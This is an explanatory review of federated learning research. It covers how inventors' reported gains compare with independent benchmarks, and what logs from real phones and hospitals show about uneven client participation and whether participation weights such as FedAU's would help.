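Other researchers have tested FedAU as a baseline for their own methods. *Efficient Federated Learning against Heterogeneous and Non-stationary Client Unavailability* (2024) introduced FedAWE, which consistently beat FedAU and the other methods that neither store old updates nor use known participation rates. It occasionally beat MIFA and FedVARP as well. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026) compared a method called FedSWE with FedAU, MIFA, FedVARP and weights based on known rates. Both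 papers are useful checks because they let participation rates change over time, which the proof for FedAU does not cover. But the researchers had the same reasons to favour their own methods as Wang and Ji had to favour FedAU.

An independent test would require little new software, because Morafah and colleagues published FedZoo-Bench, a library of 22 federated methods that users can run under the same conditions. Choosing a realistic link between clients' data and their availability would be harder, and that link determines how much participation weights can help.

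### Why inventors report larger gains

The gains that inventors report for their methods are often several times as large as those in independent tests. In October 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* introduced FedLEx, which beat FedAvg by 18.7 and 28.8 points on two traffic-sign datasets with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. At the same parameter, the best of the five newer methods in the medical-image comparison beat FedAvg by 0.9 and 4.5 points, and the best alternative to FedAvg in Flower Hub gained at most 3.9. FedAU gained 2 to 6 points, and averaged-data FedMix gained 7.4 in its inventors' main CIFAR-10 test.

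These figures come from different methods and data, so the gap between them does not measure inventors' bias. In the FedLEx test, only two of the 20 clients trained in each round, which makes FedAvg unstable when each client has few classes. The FedMix method that uses averaged data allows a more direct comparison, because a rival group also tested it on CIFAR-10 with two classes per client. It gained only 0.9 points in the rival group's test, but the training settings were different and the group was promoting its own method.

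Large gains can also appear in independent tests when FedAvg gets too little training. FedDyn's 14.4-point lead over FedAvg on blood cells is as large as many of the gains inventors report for their own methods, but it almost vanished when clients went through their data five times per round instead of once. Before adopting a new method, a designer could tune FedAvg's learning rate and number of local passes on their own data. This takes some computation but needs no new algorithm or extra information from clients.

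## What observation of real devices and institutions shows

The case for participation weights depends on whether real clients participate unevenly and whether their participation is related to their data. Records from phones show that participation is very uneven and that a phone's data is related to its speed and availability, but studies differ on how much this harms the model.

### Which phones can train, and when

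*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's live system for Android phones, which had about 10 million daily active devices across several applications. A phone could train only while idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. It needed a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory. The memory rule causes enrollment bias because it permanently excludes some phones, while the other conditions cause participation bias. Bonawitz and colleagues note that in some countries most people rarely have access to an unmetered network.

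Phones meet these conditions mostly at night. In a mainly American population, four times as many phones took part at the busiest time of day as at the quietest. The server starts a round only when enough phones are available, so it completes more rounds at night.

Some phones train without affecting the model. On average, 6–10% of phones dropped out of a round, and more did so in the daytime, when owners are more likely to pick them up. To allow for this, the server invited 30% more phones than it needed. It ignored those that finished last, which systematically favours fast phones. In a log of about 1.5 million training sessions, 75% ended with an accepted update, 22% finished too late and 2% stopped early.

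Designers can loosen some of these rules. *Mayfly* (2024), which describes a system for computing private statistics on phones, attributes the strictest conditions to the heavy demands of the training software and compares how many devices can be reached under different rules. *FLINT* (2023) suggests that small models can be trained on phones that aren't charging, but that demanding models should be trained only when the battery is above 80%.

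### A week of records from 136,000 phones

For *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) used logs from a keyboard app to work out when phones would have been available for training. The app recorded changes in charging, network connection and screen use on 136,000 phones, mainly in Southeast Asia and Latin America, for one week from 31 January 2020. Yang and colleagues then trained models in a simulation rather than on the phones. The simulation replayed the logs and let a phone train only when its log met Google's conditions.

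By the time the simulated model reached its target accuracy, after 6 to 24 hours, more than 30% of the phones had never taken part. The most active 30% did 81% of the computation. When every phone was always available, the top 30% still did 54%, so chance explains some of the inequality. Most of the rest came from changes in the phones' state, such as charging and network connection. Slow hardware contributed less.

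Because a phone must be idle to train, people who use their phones a lot take part less often. This weakens the case for weighting clients in proportion to their participation.

FedAvg was slightly less accurate than it was with identical phones that were always available. Its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.0% on handwritten characters and from 9.9% to 9.3% on next-word prediction with text from the keyboard app. Training took 1.7 times as long on average.

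The records also showed a weakness in q-FedAvg, which gives more weight to clients with high losses. On the keyboard text, it reduced the variance of accuracy between phones by 10.5% when all phones were always available, but by only 3.7% with realistic availability. A phone that never takes part cannot gain influence, however high its loss. FedeRage also relies on high losses and has the same limitation.

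*FedScale* (2021), a benchmark for federated learning, uses the same phone records, so the daily cycles and short periods of availability in its data are not independent evidence.

### Links between data and availability

*Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes the live training of a model for search suggestions in Google's phone keyboard, on phones set to the United States or Canada. The model's average loss and the number of examples per round both rose and fell with the time of day, which suggests that phones available at different hours hold different data. One possible reason is that phones charging by day are more often old ones with weak batteries. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, similarly describes daily cycles of availability that vary with demographics and geography.

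A phone's hardware is also related to its owner's data. In *Towards Fair Federated Recommendation Learning* (2022), Maeng, Lu and colleagues examined a recommender system with billions of users and divided the users' devices into three tiers by capability. For one important feature, some values occurred almost only on low-end devices and others were very rare there. When Maeng and colleagues trained a model without data from low-end devices, accuracy for those devices fell 17.6 times as much as the average.

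This ratio doesn't show how serious the loss was, because they did not publish the absolute figures. They also describe no live federated training. They measured what devices could do, not how often those devices took part, so their result is better evidence about enrollment rules, such as Google's memory requirement, than about participation weights.

The clearest evidence from live devices comes from Meta. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) trained a next-word predictor on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. It compared waiting for every phone in a round with inviting 30% more phones than needed and dropping the slowest. It also tested asynchronous training, in which the server uses updates as they arrive, even if the global model has changed in the meantime. The table shows perplexity after a million client updates, where lower is better. The last group is clients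 at the 99th percentile for amount of data.

| Rule | All clients | Clients with the most data | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for every phone | 68.4 | 47.8 | 131 hours |
| Drop the slowest phones | 73.0 | 73.2 | 19 hours |
| Asynchronous training | 57.3 | 38.5 | 18 hours |

Dropping slow phones raised perplexity by 7% overall but by 53% for the clients with the most data. Those clients are often slow because they have more examples to process. The asynchronous rule did best, but it also updated the global model more often, so its lead doesn't measure the effect of including slow phones. Comparing the first two rows shows that effect more clearly.

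Yang and colleagues tested the link between availability and text directly by comparing two simulations. In one, each phone's availability record stayed with the same person's text, and in the other, they assigned the records at random. The difference in accuracy was trivial compared with the effect of limited availability. Either the text had little to do with availability, or the link affected too few people to change overall accuracy. Huba and colleagues' results show that the change for some users can be much larger even when the overall change is modest.

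### When losing slow clients matters

*Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (Hard, Girgis and colleagues, 2024) measured client speed in a live system that learned to recognize spoken keywords. The median training time was 26 seconds, and the 99th percentile was 270 seconds. Part of the difference came from the amount of data, but each training step also took 5–10 times as long at the 99th percentile as at the median.

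They then simulated slow clients on public datasets. When speed depended only on the amount of data, dropping the slowest clients often did not lower accuracy and sometimes improved it. In other tests, only slow clients held certain data, such as the digits 0 to 4. Dropping those clients usually lowered accuracy, both on those data and overall.

The harm was smaller for posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, when only slow clients had posts about mathematics or C++. Hard and colleagues attribute this to language being similar across topics, which lets a model learn much of what it needs from other clients. In Huba and colleagues' live test, the people with the most data probably also wrote differently from others, since quantity alone would not easily explain such a large loss.

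Hard and colleagues suspect that slow phones also connect less often, but they did not measure this. If they are right, a server that drops late updates would further reduce the contributions of phones that already connect less often.

### Unequal delivery over simulated Wi-Fi

In *Hidden in Rounds* (September 2026), Bashir and Dagiuklas took participation rates from a network simulator, a middle ground between inventing rates and observing them. They placed 20, 50 or 100 clients at random within 20 metres of a simulated Wi-Fi access point. Clients further away tended to deliver a smaller share of their data frames, the units in which Wi-Fi sends data. They used each client's share to set its lasting probability of taking part, then trained FedAvg on Fashion-MNIST. For comparison, they gave every client the average of these probabilities.

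The experiments showed no clear harm from unequal participation. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, accuracy on the worst class was 0.9 to 10.2 points lower in the reported settings. Accuracy on the main class of the client least likely to take part was 1.0 to 2.6 points lower. All the 95% confidence intervals included zero, but some were very wide, including one that ran from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 15. Five runs per setting were therefore too few to rule out substantial harm.

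The test was also unlikely to produce a large effect. Even with this skew, more than half of the clients held examples of each class. Among 100 clients, the one least likely to take part had only nine examples of its main class. Clients' positions were random, so their data and participation were related only by chance, whereas Wang and Ji linked the two in their simulations of FedAU. Bashir and Dagiuklas did not test participation weights.

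A whole model update is also harder to deliver than a single frame. The study's update was 178 KB, which would fill about 119 packets of 1,500 bytes. Without retries, a client would have a 30% chance of delivering all of them if 99% of packets got through, and a 9% chance if 98% did. Wi-Fi resends lost frames, but small differences in connection quality could still cause larger differences in participation than the study assumed.

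### Aggregation rules in production

The published descriptions of Google's and Meta's systems don't include participation weights. Google used FedAvg and picked phones at random from those connected. Meta's asynchronous rule weights an update by the number of examples used to compute it and by how out of date it is. These descriptions are from 2019 and 2021, and both companies may have changed their rules since.

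Meta's system uses participation history to select clients rather than to weight them. Each phone records when it has taken part, which Huba and colleagues say helps make selection fair and unbiased. This is closer to Behfar and Mortier's proposal, which would select rare clients more often, than to FedAU's weights.

Participation should be easier to track among hospitals, because a network of 20 known institutions can record which ones take part in each round. But the FeTS challenges simulate the training, so they provide little evidence of how often real hospitals take part.

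### Why phones' histories are hard to use

Google designed its system to let phones take part anonymously, and the system does not store individual updates. A server can't calculate a phone's participation rate if it can't recognize the phone when it returns. With secure aggregation, which hides individual updates, the server can't weight one phone's update either.

FedAU avoids both problems because each phone keeps its own counters and applies its own weight. But resetting or replacing the phone could erase those counters. The server also couldn't detect a mistaken weight of 1,000 inside the encrypted sum. Google checks that devices and apps are genuine, but this would not catch a genuine phone with a faulty counter.

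A greater difficulty is that many phones may take part only once. Google trained its next-word model for 3,000 rounds on data from 1.5 million users, or 500 different users for every round. A typical round included a few hundred phones, so most users probably contributed only once or twice.

FedAU barely corrects for differences in how often such phones take part. Suppose one phone takes part on average once in 3,000 rounds and another takes part three times. The first should get three times the weight of the second, but with a cutoff of 50, their average weights would be 49.6 and 48.8. Removing the cutoff wouldn't help phones that take part only once, because without it a phone's first update always has a weight of 1.

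Grouping similar phones, as Wang and Ji suggest, is more promising. Google's system already logs the phone model, the version of Android and how often training runs, without personal identifiers. A server could use totals from these logs to estimate the participation rate for each type of phone. *FLINT* describes another source, the session logs that many apps already keep, which can show when different devices meet given conditions.

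These estimates would still miss differences between people with the same kind of phone, and they would not correct for phones that never enroll.

### What a live comparison would need to measure

Google's federated next-word model put the correct word first 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for an older model based on counts of word sequences. It also did better in live use than a similar neural network trained on a server. FedAvg can therefore produce a useful model despite unequal participation. Bonawitz and colleagues had not seen bias cause problems in practice, but they expected this to depend on the application and the population.

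These tests didn't compare FedAvg with a version that corrects for participation, so they can't show whether this correction would have improved the model. An overall score could also miss harm to a small group. If accuracy fell by 4 points for 5% of users, the average would fall by only 0.2 points.

Researchers could test participation weights directly by training two models at the same time on the same population, one with the weights and one without, and tuning both equally well. They would then need to compare results by phone type, region and participation rate. Huba and colleagues ran their synchronous and asynchronous methods at the same time so that the comparison would be fair.

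They would also need to test the models on phones that rarely or never train. An evaluation that runs only while a phone is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi leaves out many of the people participation weights are meant to help. Measuring how well the suggestions work during ordinary use would include these people, as long as their phones can run the finished model.
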